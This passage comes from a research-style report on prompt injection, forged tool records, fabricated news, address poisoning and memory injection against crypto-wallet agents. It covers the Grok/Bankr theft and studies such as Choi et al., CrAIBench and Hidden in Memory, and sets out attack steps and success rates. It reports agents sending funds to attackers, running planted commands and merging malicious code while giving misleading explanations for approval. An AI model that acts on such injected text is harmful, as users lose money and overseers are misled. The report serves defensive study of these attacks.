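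ForkLog reports that on 7 March 2025 a user asked Grok to suggest a name and symbol for a token that Bankr could create. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankr created the token. Grok's interactions with Bankr produced 17 tokens in all, according to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025). Bankr's developers then stopped their bot from responding to Grok. Bankr's founder, known as Deployer, said in an interview reported by Coinlive that nobody had designed Grok to manage a wallet or its funds.

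The March 2025 episode created the token that somebody stole fourteen months later, and it showed that a reply from Grok could make Bankr act. The episode itself was not a theft. *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), an entry in the OECD's automated monitor of AI incidents, classifies it as a hazard because the news coverage described no actual harm.

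CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft from posts on X and the transaction on Base. The attacker wrote a public post to Grok that contained a message in Morse code. Grok decoded the message and posted it in plain English. The reply tagged Bankr's bot and asked it to send the tokens to the attacker's address. Bankr treated the reply as a command from the owner of Grok's wallet and sent the tokens.

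The post is the least certain part of this account because the attacker deleted it. CryptoSlate couldn't examine it, and Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* reports that nobody has recovered its exact wording. The claim that it contained Morse code comes from other people's descriptions, but the transfer is recorded on the public ledger.

The attacker also needed the wallet to hold a Bankr membership NFT, which gave the wallet wider powers to transfer tokens. Cryptoast's *Plus de 200 000 dollars volés à une IA* reports that Bankr checked for this NFT before it signed the transfer. Accounts differ on how the wallet got it. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found it there before the theft. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* and Live Bitcoin News both report that the attacker sent it to the wallet, and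 AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says the attacker "reportedly" did so. The ledger records who sent each NFT, so checking it could settle this.

If the attacker did supply the membership NFT, Bankr let a stranger expand the powers of someone else's wallet by sending it an NFT. The NFT's presence in a wallet doesn't show that the owner asked for the extra powers.

The accounts agree on the 3 billion tokens but value them differently. BeInCrypto gives the loss as $150,000 in its headline, but its article values the tokens at nearly $174,000 when they left the wallet. CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000, and Cryptoast goes up to about $210,000. Some of the difference may come from the price each outlet used. The attacker sold quickly and the price collapsed, so the sale may have brought in less than any estimate based on the earlier price.

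Deployer said that the attacker had returned 80% and that the DRB community would discuss what to do about the rest. According to BeInCrypto, a community group called the DRB Task Force said that the attacker offered the 80% only after its members had obtained his personal details, and it called the case outright theft. But according to a report republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, all the funds were returned to Grok's wallet as ether and USDC. The 80% figure has better support, since it comes from Bankr and the Task Force didn't dispute it. Either way, the recovery depended on finding the attacker and on his cooperation.

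Bankr called this a prompt injection, but it is better described as a confused deputy attack. Grok's account had authority over a wallet, and Grok would post wording supplied by anyone who asked. Bankr had been built to treat posts from an account as commands from the wallet's owner. Unlike in the attack through Alice's description, the attacker wrote to Grok directly, and the request to translate Morse code was an ordinary one for a chatbot. The reply did come from Grok's account, but the command in it came from someone with no authority over the money.

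Vadim, an agent specialist quoted by Cryptoast, doubts that smarter models are the answer, though a more suspicious Grok might have refused to post the decoded message. He says that developers should stop treating a model's text as permission to move money. Bankr's earlier block on Grok supports his view, because it did not require either model to judge what a reply meant. Deployer said that an earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, and that his team lost the block when it rewrote the software.

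Bankr has since added a stronger block on Grok's account. It also pointed owners to settings that restrict the keys other programs use to reach Bankr, and to a switch that stops Bankr from acting on replies on X. BeInCrypto presents these settings as new, but CryptoSlate reports they already existed.

The block prevents a repeat through Grok, but another automated account with a Bankr wallet could have the same weakness if it repeats what strangers ask it to post. The switch would fix that if someone turns it on. According to Deployer, nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet, so an optional setting might well have stayed off.

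### Orders in on-chain text

The DRB tokens moved on a blockchain, but the attacker posted the instructions on X, and the attackers Zscaler described put theirs on websites. Both cases show that text from strangers can lead an agent to make or attempt a cryptocurrency payment, but neither shows whether an agent will obey a token name or an ENS description. If the attacker did send Grok's wallet the membership NFT, that step took place on a blockchain, but the NFT worked as a permission, not as text.

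In *Autonomous AI Agents With Wallet Access*, a forum discussion on the website of the blockchain company BlockEden, a participant called Sophia lists token names, transaction messages and smart contract event logs as places where an attacker could plant instructions. The discussion followed the launch of several wallet products for agents in February 2026. Two other participants then describe their own tests, but their claims are unverified.

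One participant says he created a token on Base whose name contained an order to transfer all USDC to a given address. He asked an agent whether the token was a good investment, and the agent included the name in the context for its analysis. He writes that on a simple agent without filtering "the injection would have worked". His account covers the first two of the four steps and predicts the others, but he doesn't report that the model obeyed or that any money moved.

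Another participant reports a test with a token on a test network, where the money has no value. The token's description contained a false claim that the project's team had approved it and an instruction to invest the maximum. Claude flagged the description as suspicious, while a "less sophisticated model" recommended the maximum investment. This goes further than the other test because a model did change its advice, but the participant doesn't name the weaker model or mention a purchase. The model may also have relied on the false claim rather than followed the instruction.

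Neither participant gives the token's address, the agent's code or the number of attempts, so a reader can't repeat the tests. The ElizaOS experiments provide firmer evidence, but in those, researchers planted text in the memory of agents with wallets, not in token names.

The forum claims are worth taking seriously because a model processes a token name as part of the same sequence as everything else in its context, just as it does a product review. If a model obeys instructions in reviews, its developer shouldn't assume that it will ignore them in token names.

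The rates could still be quite different. An order to transfer money looks out of place in a token's name, which may make it easier for a model to recognise. It is also much further from the task of judging an investment than advice to invest the maximum is, and Wang and colleagues found that attacks far from the user's task succeeded less often.

A researcher could run a convincing test cheaply on a test network. They would run the same agent on a token with an ordinary name for comparison, and publish the token's address, the agent's code, the exact model version and the number of attempts. The results should also record separately whether the name reached the model's context, whether the model requested a transfer and whether the wallet signed it. If no money moves, these records would show whether the tool never returned the name, the model didn't follow the instruction in it, or the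 wallet blocked the payment.

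## False claims and forged records

Suppose Alice lets a profile service edit her ENS description but not her address record. A dishonest employee of the service adds a false notice to the description that the address record is out of date and that alice.eth has a new payment address, which is actually the employee's. A user then asks a payment agent to send Alice 100 USDC. Even if the agent ignores every instruction from strangers, it may send the money to the employee, because the notice contains no instruction and appears to be information the agent needs to pay Alice.

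The employee could also format the description to look like a second, newer address record from the lookup tool. This could fool even a model that wouldn't believe a stranger's claim, if it mistakes the employee's text for the tool's output. Someone with no access to Alice's records could instead plant a false payment in the user's transaction history, where an agent might look for her address. A check that catches one of these deceptions can miss the others.

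### How a model misreads a record

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, a study of forged records, Choi, Kim and colleagues separate an agent's context into instructions and data. They treat data as trusted if the tool or the agent generates it itself, and as untrusted if an attacker can control it. In an email, the field names, such as "sender" and "body", are trusted, and so is the sender's address, which the mail service fills in. The subject and the body are untrusted.

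Write *I* for the instructions, *T* for the trusted data, *U* for the untrusted data and *A* for text that an attacker adds to the untrusted data. An instruction injection succeeds when

LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*).

The left side is what the agent's software really sends to the model. The sign ≈ means that the two outputs are almost the same, so the model behaves as if the user or the developer had written the attacker's text. A forged record succeeds when

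LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*).

Here the model behaves as if the tool had generated the attacker's text. It still follows the right instructions, but with the wrong data.

Older software has a reliable way to stop this. Tools often return data in JSON, a format that puts quotation marks around each piece of text and curly brackets around each record. A program that reads JSON, called a parser, follows exact rules about these marks. If someone types a quotation mark into a description, the tool adds a backslash in front of it. The parser then treats it as an ordinary character, so nothing in the description can end it early.

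A language model has no fixed rule for where one record ends and the next begins. It has learned from examples what records usually look like, so text that resembles a boundary between records, even loosely, can affect its output much as a real boundary would. When Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, forgeries with quotation marks preceded by backslashes succeeded 41.8% of the time. Forgeries that used dollar signs instead of quotation marks succeeded 38.8% of the time, although no JSON parser would accept them.

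Forged records succeeded more often when they were complete. Across six models, a complete fake record succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of JSON tests, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for fake fields that didn't form a valid structure.

### Forgeries in tests

The researchers used 157 test cases based on emails, calendars, GitHub comments, web pages and similar material. They asked each model a simple question, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events there were, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the attacker's data.

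| Model | Success on JSON | Success on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The web attacks were easier in one respect, because browsing agents don't add backslashes to the text of a page and the attacker could copy the real marks exactly. The web percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests few test cases, so the ranking of the models on the web attacks is uncertain. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But GPT-5.2 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini, so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to fool in this way.

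Choi and colleagues then ran GPT-5.2 as an agent on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated workplace, banking and travel tasks. They used its 935 instruction injections and added 108 forgeries. With no extra defence, the instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and the forgeries 49.1%. Under the defences they tried, the instruction injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time and the forgeries up to 50.0%.

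The difference makes sense given what the defences look for. A filter trained to find injected instructions flagged none of the 108 forgeries, which contained no such instructions. Another defence, which used a model to judge whether the agent's actions fitted the user's request, flagged 14 forgeries and gave the right reason for only one. The actions usually did fit the request, since the agent was doing the right task with false data. Only strict tracking of data outside the model stopped every forgery, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

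The 0.2% doesn't mean that instruction injection is solved. Shopping agents running on GPT-5, a slightly older model, did far worse in *Who Pays the Price?*, though the tasks and attacks were different. The AgentDojo attacks were also public, so model developers may have trained against them or similar ones.

### Forgeries in real products

The researchers also attacked three agents that browse the web: Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and NanoBrowser. Each agent's software gives the model a summary of the page that numbers every button. The attacker posts a product review that imitates the summary's entry for a harmless button but carries the number of the button that buys the product. When a user asks the agent to summarize the reviews, the model selects the seemingly harmless button to see more of them. The software then presses the button with that number and buys the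 product.

The attack worked because the three agents numbered page elements in order, so the attacker could predict each element's number. It failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gave the elements random identifiers.

The programming agents Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI had a similar weakness. In one attack, the user asked the agent to apply a fix from a GitHub discussion, but only if it came from the project's maintainer. The attacker posted a comment that contained a fake maintainer's comment, and the agent ran the attacker's command on the user's computer.

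In another attack, the user asked the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it was safe. The attacker's description of the change contained a fake tool result showing harmless code. The agent treated the fake result as its own inspection of the change and merged the malicious code without reading it.

Most of these agents asked the user for approval first, but this gave little protection. Claude in Chrome's request didn't identify the button. The programming agents' explanations repeated the false belief that had caused the action, for example that the maintainer had recommended the command. A user who relies on that explanation will probably approve. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, and the products may have changed since.

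### Fabricated news

A false claim doesn't have to imitate a tool's output. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) measured how easily false claims change the decisions of a simulated agent that trades US stocks. The agent made a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, supplying recent prices, some standard indicators, the agent's holdings and a news feed. The model chose whether to buy, sell or hold, and gave a number of shares.

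The simulated attacker could only post text in public. The researchers recorded the agent's decision when given ordinary news, then added one fabricated item. They counted the attack as successful if the action or the number of shares changed.

| Type of attack | What the attacker posts | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated event | A report that police have arrested the chief executive | 79.1% |
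| Fake indicators | Invented readings that point to a price rise | 64.8% |
| Invented agreement | One conclusion, presented as the view of several sources | 61.6% |
| Selective evidence | A few chosen indicators, with advice to use only those | 52.5% |
| Sentiment | A vague statement that opinion has turned | 50.7% |

The researchers wrote five texts of each type and tested each text ten times on each of 15 stocks, for a total of 3,750 runs. These texts changed an average of 61.7% of the agent's decisions. Instruction injections, such as orders to ignore the trading policy, changed 13.8% of decisions in 3,000 runs. A quarter of those 3,000 runs tested attempts to misuse tools that the agent didn't have. Without them, the figure is 16.2%.

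Wang and Saxena attribute the difference to the agent's policy of trading on news. The agent follows that policy when it acts on false news, whereas an injected order has to override it. The two groups overlap slightly, because the selective-evidence texts also include instructions on how to decide. Without those texts, the average for false information would be slightly higher, at 64%.

Counting any change as a success may overstate how useful the attacks are to an attacker. In a separate test of 990 runs with 22 kinds of event, the researchers also recorded which way each post was meant to push the agent. The decision changed in 543 runs, and in 474 of those (87%) the agent did what the attacker wanted.

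The researchers also checked whether the model's answer changed without an attack, and it didn't in any of 150 repeated runs. But they acknowledge that this check added no text to the feed, so some of the attack's measured effect could come from adding any block of text.

The agent also had no tools, so it couldn't look up whether the police had arrested anyone. The experiment therefore measures how an agent responds to a claim it can't check, and an agent that can search might do better. Using a stronger model helped somewhat. On five of the strongest attacks, GPT-4o-mini changed 65% of its decisions, GPT-4o 44% and GPT-5 45%.

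The financial harm was small. A single false story changed the final value of a $10,000 account by $30 or $125 on average, depending on whether the story was good or bad news. The simulation did not include the effect of the agents' trades on prices, so it doesn't show that such a story could cause a crash.

The fabricated arrest and the fabricated resignation of a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue each changed the decision in every run on all 15 stocks. When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the urgent wording from the report of the arrest, it no longer changed the decision in any run. This result needs repeating because it comes from only five runs per wording on one stock. If it holds, the model was responding more to the report's style than to evidence that it was true, and an attacker can copy that style for free.

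Genuine news has the same style as false reports. The researchers argue that a filter can't tell a true report of an arrest from a false one from the text alone, because the difference is whether the police made the arrest. Knowing who published the report may not be enough either. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500, a US stock index, lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. The post came from the agency's real account, so it would have passed a check of its origin.

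Using several models helped only in some arrangements. When three analyst models reported to a fourth, which combined their views for the trader, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 9%. When three analysts debated and the trader read the debate, it was 74%. The analysts in both arrangements read the same news feed, so their agreement wasn't independent confirmation. Wang and Saxena recommend confirming claims through separate feeds, but they didn't test that.

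### False payments in a real history

Planting payments is already a common crime against people, known as address poisoning. It usually goes like this:

1. A user pays Alice, and the attacker's program sees the payment on the public ledger.
2. The program finds an address whose first and last digits match those of Alice's address.
3. Within minutes, the attacker records a transfer between the user and the lookalike address.
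4. The user later copies an address from the history and takes the lookalike for Alice's, since many wallets show only the first and last digits.

Nobody can choose an Ethereum address freely, because software computes it from a secret key through a hash. An attacker has to generate random keys until one gives an address with the desired digits. Each additional hexadecimal digit to match multiplies the work by 16, so matching the first three and last four takes about 16⁷, or 268 million, attempts. Ordinary computers can do this, and one large group of attackers seems to use graphics processors to match more digits.

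An attacker can get the lookalike address into the history in three ways. The first is to send the user a tiny amount of a real token from that address. The second is to create a counterfeit token, whose contract can record transfers between any two accounts, and copy the amount of the real payment. The third is to record a transfer of zero in a real token, since popular token contracts let anyone record such a transfer from one account to another. According to *There Will Be Spam* (2026), no balance changes, but the contract still emits a transfer event, which appears in the history.

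A zero-value transfer makes it look as if the user has paid the lookalike address before. Most poisoning now uses these transfers or similar ones with counterfeit tokens. In *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum*, Dau, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) identified about 56 million poisoning transfers between November 2022 and May 2025. They found that about 88% went from the target to the lookalike.

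Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, measured the crime on two blockchains from July 2022 to June 2024.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning transfers | 17.4 million | 252.7 million |
| Targeted addresses | 1.3 million | 16.1 million |
| Payments to lookalikes | 1,738 | 4,895 |
| Total lost | $79.3 million | $4.5 million |
| Median payment | $2,160 | $85 |

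On Ethereum, only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, but attempts were still profitable on average because each cost about a dollar and brought in about $4.56 ($79.3 million / 17.4 million). On BNB Smart Chain, an attempt cost about a cent and brought in 1.8 cents. These averages leave out the cost of generating addresses. Many attackers probably earned much less than the Ethereum average, since one payment of $20 million made up a quarter of the total there.

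The losses are a minimum, since Tsuchiya and colleagues counted only payments in a few tokens tied to the dollar. Dau and colleagues included ether and a hundred other tokens, covered a later period, and found $166 million in losses on Ethereum alone. In their largest example, from May 2024, the victim first sent 0.05 ether to the right address, possibly as a test. Within minutes, a lookalike address with the same first four and last six digits appeared in the victim's history, along with a counterfeit transfer of 0.05. About an hour later, the victim sent the lookalike 1,155 WBTC (a token that represents bitcoin), worth about $70 million.

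Suppose a user tells an agent to pay Alice 100 USDC at "the address I used last time". The agent's tool returns the recent transfers, newest first. The first entry is a transfer of zero USDC from the user to a lookalike address, and the real payment to Alice is below it. An agent that takes the request literally and picks the latest outgoing transfer will pay the attacker.

An agent has an advantage over a person because software can easily compare all forty digits. That helps only if the agent already has Alice's real address, but here the user has asked it to get the address from the history. If the agent takes the latest recipient, the attacker can use any address, not just a lookalike.

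No one seems to have published a test of this request with a real model. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) tests a check on transactions with 260 scenarios, ten of which are payments to lookalike addresses. A script proposes each payment, so the scenarios don't show whether a model would have chosen the wrong address. The attack's success rate against people, one in 10,000, is also a poor guide, because most people who receive a poisoning transfer never copy an address from their history afterwards, whereas this user has told the agent to do so.

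### Which check catches which deception

Software can defeat a forged record by tracking which tool produced each value and where the value came from. For example, the wallet can compare the recipient with the address record of alice.eth before it signs. The forged record inside the description then has no effect, even if the model treats it as genuine.

Giving the model better labels and relying on it to read them is a weaker defense. Choi and colleagues added random characters to the field names so that an attacker couldn't imitate them, but forgeries still succeeded in 28.7% of the AgentDojo attacks. The successful forgeries added a fake entry to a list, such as an extra transaction in a payment history. When the user asked for a total, the model included the fake entry even though its field names lacked the right characters. Ordinary software that added up the tool's actual records would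 have left it out.

Similar checks work against planted payments. The tool can filter out all transfers except those of more than zero, in the real USDC contract, that the user's own key authorised. In an ordinary account, this removes all three kinds of poisoning transfer, because the attacker can't sign for the user. Accounts run by a smart contract need a more careful filter, since someone else may submit their transactions. The filter also won't remove a payment the user has already made to a lookalike address by mistake, because her key authorised it.

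None of this stops the employee's false notice about a new address, because the metadata correctly identifies the text as the description of alice.eth. The simplest protection is for the agent to recognise that the payment doesn't depend on the notice, since the user chose the name and the address record gives the address. If the agent has reason to take the notice seriously, it needs confirmation from a source the employee doesn't control. Alice's website isn't enough if the same service maintains it. A call to a number the user had before the notice appeared would be much better.

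Who controls the sources matters, not how many there are. One person can run many accounts, as the fake reviewers in the ERC-8004 registries did. Wang and Saxena found that invented agreement between sources changed 62% of decisions.

Some claims are easier to check because the ledger determines the answer. If a description warns that a charge will take 90% of a transfer, software can simulate the transfer and measure how much arrives. A reported arrest can't be checked this way, and when a true story first breaks, there may be no second source yet. A trading agent that waits for a second source will miss some profitable trades, but a payment of 100 USDC can usually wait until Alice answers the phone.

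## Permanent records and agent memory

Once Alice learns of the false notice in her ENS description, she can overwrite it. If the employee had put the same words in a message inside an Ethereum transaction, nobody could delete them. In a May 2026 draft standard on the Ethereum Magicians forum, Tiago Merlini Ferrão, a developer who runs agents under ERC-8004, argued that this kind of permanence makes on-chain injection "categorically worse" than injection elsewhere.

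Merlini Ferrão argues that on-chain text is permanent, cannot be patched, and affects every agent that reads it. He contrasts a poisoned ENS record with a malicious response from an online service, which is temporary, can be fixed, and affects a single request. He concludes that the only workable defence is at the point where the agent reads the text, and he proposes ways to filter and label it there.

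He cites one incident, a loss of more than $150,000 involving Bankr, which he classes as off-chain. It appears to be the theft from Grok's wallet, although he dates it to early 2025. He gives no case in which permanent text harmed anyone, so the argument depends on whether its premises are true.

### What stays and what changes

A blockchain has a history, which is the list of all past transactions, and a current state, which is the result of applying them in order. The state includes account balances and the value of each ENS record. A new transaction can change the state but cannot alter past transactions.

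When Alice overwrites her description, the ENS contract returns the new text. The old text stays in the transaction that set it, where an agent that investigates the name's past might still find it, but an ordinary lookup tool reads only the current state. The owner of a poisoned ENS record, Merlini Ferrão's main example of permanent text, can therefore correct it in a minute for a small fee.

Other records differ a good deal.

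| Text | Who can change what agents now read | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Message in transaction data | Nobody | The message |
| Token name | Usually nobody, since most token contracts fix the name | The name |
| ENS text record | The name's owner and anyone the owner authorises | The old text, in the history |
| NFT description on a web server | Whoever controls the file | Any copies that others made |
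| NFT description on IPFS | Whoever can make the contract point to another file | The old file, while someone hosts it |
| ERC-8004 registration file | The agent's owner, by changing the link or the file | The old link, in the history |
| GitHub comment | Its author, the project's maintainers and GitHub | Notification emails and other copies |
| Web page | The site's owner; the hosting company can remove it | Archived copies |

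(IPFS is a file-sharing network that computes a file's address from its contents. Changing the file changes its address, so nobody can quietly replace a file at the same address.)

Only the first two rows fit the premise well. Even there, "permanent" means that nobody can force every copy to be deleted, and not every computer keeps a copy. Since 2025, Ethereum's main programs have let operators delete transaction data from before September 2022 to save disk space. Anyone who needs that data has to get it from someone who kept it.

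Text that can change poses its own risk because a security review of it can become outdated. A marketplace might find an NFT's description harmless and approve the NFT for its agents, but if the description is on a web server, the creator can replace it with an attack the next day. A review of a token name that nobody can change stays valid, so an attacker who wants to pass a review first would choose the replaceable file.

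### Who can remove the text

Being able to change a record helps only if the person who controls the record wants to change it. Alice will remove a notice that a dishonest employee planted, but if she is the attacker, she'll leave the notice up. She can pay for many years of registration in advance, and ENS has no moderator who can overrule her.

On the web, a victim can usually ask a third party to remove malicious content. A hosting company can shut down a fake documentation page like the one Zscaler found, and GitHub can delete a malicious comment or suspend the account that posted it. This difference between the stores is the strongest part of the argument.

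The difference in permanence between on-chain and off-chain injection is easy to overstate. Takedowns take time, and the attacker can put the same page on another host. Many malicious pages stay up because nobody reports them. A page can also reach as many agents as an ENS record can, and probably more, since an agent reads Alice's description only when somebody looks up her name. Merlini Ferrão's comparison uses a single response from an online service, which is about the most short-lived form of off-chain injection.

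Some off-chain text is also hard to erase. Git, which most programmers use to track changes to code, links each version to the previous one with a hash, much as a blockchain links its blocks. A project's maintainers can rewrite the history in their own copy, but not in copies other people have already downloaded. The Internet Archive saves old versions of web pages, so an attack can remain readable there after its author deletes the original, although the Archive accepts removal requests.

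### Filtering what the chain cannot delete

Merlini Ferrão proposes a kind of patch, although he writes that there is "no patch path". A developer can change the lookup tool so that it no longer returns descriptions. This makes Alice's text and all other descriptions harmless to this agent, including any that attackers write later.

Services that sit between the blockchain and the agent can hide malicious data from many agents at once. Most applications read the ledger through an indexer, a company or program that copies ledger data into a searchable database. If an indexer hides a malicious token name, every application that depends on that indexer stops seeing the name. Wallet programs already hide many spam tokens from their users this way.

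Hiding text is less effective than deleting it. Each indexer and wallet has to hide the text separately, and an agent that reads the ledger directly still receives all of it. Indexers can also hide legitimate projects by mistake. An attacker can then create another token with a slightly different name for little more than a network fee.

Nobody can remove a transaction message, and usually nobody can remove a token name. An ENS record normally can't be removed against its owner's will. Agent operators therefore can't rely on someone else to remove malicious text from the source, and an agent built in 2030 could still read an attack from 2026. But permanence doesn't make the text more likely to fool a model. An old attack may even work less well, because its wording stays the same while models and filters change.

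The permanence of payments matters more than the permanence of text. The agent that pays the employee can't get the USDC back, and the same would be true if it had read the false notice on a web page.

### Copies in an agent's memory

An agent can also make text last by saving it. Each session (one conversation or task) normally starts with a fresh context, so many agents keep a memory, which is text that their software saves during or after one session and searches in later ones. If an agent saved the employee's notice as "alice.eth has moved to a new address", it may pay the employee next month, long after Alice has corrected her description. Memory injection means planting text in an agent's stored history so that it affects later sessions.

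Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, studied this at Princeton University with ElizaOS, a free framework for building agents that trade, hold wallets and post on social media. They describe an agent's context at time *t* as

*c*ₜ = (*p*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *k*, *h*ₜ),

where *p* is the user's prompt, *d* is external data such as a web page or an ENS record, *k* is fixed knowledge from the developer, and *h* is the history of earlier interactions. Write δ for the attacker's text. An ordinary indirect prompt injection changes the external data, so the agent receives (*p*ₜ, *d*ₜ + δ, *k*, *h*ₜ). If the software then saves what the agent read, a later context is

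(*p*ₜ₊₁, *d*ₜ₊₁, *k*, *h*ₜ₊₁ + δ).

Even when a new request and its data are harmless, an attacker's earlier text can remain in the agent's memory. A filter that checks only incoming data will not detect it.

### The ElizaOS experiments

The researchers first tried a simple attack that didn't need memory. They connected an ElizaOS agent to an account on X and to a wallet on Sepolia, a test network for Ethereum, and had it post and answer replies. One reply asked the agent to transfer 0.001 ether to the writer's "other account", and the agent did so. They repeated the attack on the main Ethereum network, where the agent sent real ether.

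ElizaOS never gives the model a secret key. A plugin, an add-on that performs one kind of task, holds the key and signs the transactions. The model therefore can't leak the key, but it can still use the plugin to spend the money, so the plugin is a confused deputy, much like Tymshare's compiler.

Patlan and colleagues changed the X plugin to put text from X between tags marking it as data, and told the model not to follow instructions between the tags. With this simple defence, the agent refused the request in the reply. But if the wallet's owner had recently made a legitimate transfer through another channel, no defence of this kind on X blocked the malicious request. The earlier transfer was in the agent's history and apparently made another transfer look normal.

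An attacker can't count on such a transfer, but can forge one. ElizaOS stored the conversations of all users on all platforms in one database and loaded recent parts of it into the context. The researchers used this to carry an attack from Discord, a chat service, to X:

1. The attacker sent the agent a message on Discord. It contained fake lines in the format of ElizaOS's own conversation log, including an administrator's order to send all transfers to the attacker's address and the agent's agreement to do so. The message ended with a harmless question about flowers.
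2. The agent answered the question about flowers, and the software stored the whole message.
3. A different user on X asked the agent to send 0.001 ether to an address of her choice. The software loaded the recent history, including the fake lines, into the context.
4. The model requested a transfer to the attacker's address, and the wallet sent the ether there.

The tagging defence had stopped the reply on X, but it didn't stop this attack. The fake lines combined an instruction with a forged record of the agent accepting it, which could lead the model to treat the instruction as already agreed. The user on X had done nothing unusual and had no access to the Discord conversation.

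This transfer took place on the test network, and the screenshots show it about a minute after the Discord message. The experiment therefore shows that the attack can cross from one platform and user to another, but not that it lasts for weeks. The database survives restarts, but old lines return to the context only if the software loads enough history.

The researchers also tried writing a false instruction directly into another agent's database, and that agent then sent test funds to the wrong address. This attack requires database access, whereas the one on Discord required only an account.

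### CrAIBench

Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of 166 simulated blockchain tasks and 685 attacks, to measure how often false memories work. The tasks are grouped into basic operations (such as transfers), trading, and work with DAOs and NFTs, and the attacks get more persuasive in that order. Software decides whether an attack succeeded by checking the final state of the simulation, for example who received the tokens.

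The researchers delivered the same false content in two ways. For prompt injection, they placed it in a tool's output, inside a message presented as coming from the user. For memory injection, they placed it in text introduced as a summary of the agent's past plans and actions. They tested both attacks on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Memory injection succeeded more often than prompt injection on every model. Prompt injections almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but 55.1% of memory injections did. Telling the models to ask for confirmation before any financial transaction didn't solve the problem, and it helped least in the DAO and NFT tasks. One of the false memories in those tasks was that the user had already approved the action, which gives the model a reason not to ask. That false memory wouldn't affect a confirmation screen outside the model.

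In CrAIBench, the false memory is already in the context, so the 55.1% success rate applies only after the agent has saved the text and retrieved it. The prompt injections also used a wrapper from AgentDojo that models may have learned to recognise, so some of the gap between prompt injection and memory injection may not come from any special trust in memory.

Filters that look for injected commands did little to stop malicious memories. Patlan and colleagues tested three on GPT-4o for the 2026 version of the study. The best, PromptGuard 2, missed about half of the malicious memories, and another raised false alarms on 40% of harmless tasks. The researchers suspect the filters failed because a false memory looks like a record of something the agent has already done rather than a new command.

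Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on 3,000 ordinary requests and 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added. They then tested it on 31 simple tasks with 121 attacks.

| Version of Qwen | Tasks done without attack | Tasks done under attack | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
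| Original | 83.9% | 44.6% | 85.1% |
| Original with a security warning | 83.9% | 19.0% | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 87.1% | 85.1% | 1.7% |

The warning stopped some attacks but also made the model fail at more of the user's tasks. The fine-tuned model did the tasks, and only two of the 121 attacks succeeded against it. But each task took a single step and the attacks resembled those in the training data, so the study doesn't show how the model would do on longer tasks or against attacks designed specifically for it.

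### Newer models and memory systems

The models in CrAIBench are now old, but tests on newer ones have found the same weakness. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) added an attack to an ordinary document that a user might ask an assistant to read. The attack tried to make the assistant save a false fact about the user, such as where she wants her files sent. They then opened a new session without the document and gave the assistant a task in which the false memory could affect its actions.

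Some assistants let the model decide what to save, while others use a separate program that monitors the conversation and saves what seems useful. The table gives the results for attacks meant to influence an agent's actions. For each model and each way of saving, the researchers made 200 attempts to plant a memory.

| Model | Model saved the false memory | Separate program saved it | Agent acted on it after retrieval |
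|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 80% |

The last column comes from a separate test in which the false memory was already in the store and later tasks were related to it. For those tasks, the software retrieved the memory 94% to 98% of the time. For unrelated tasks, it retrieved the memory at most 18% of the time, and agents seldom acted on it. This is a problem for payment agents, because a false memory about where to send money is related to every payment the user makes.

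Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually refused to save false memories, but it acted on 60% of those it retrieved. Refusing to save them was therefore its main protection, which would help less if another program wrote the memories. When a separate program chose which memories to retrieve, the complete attack, from planting the memory to the model acting on it, succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model.

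The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They had chosen attacks that had already succeeded in the main tests, so the results confirm that the products are vulnerable but don't measure how often a new attack would work.

How the software organises memory also matters. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems, all with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. They added an attack to one tool result in the first session, then gave the agent ordinary tasks in new sessions. They tested a plain attack and one that another model had tuned for each memory system.

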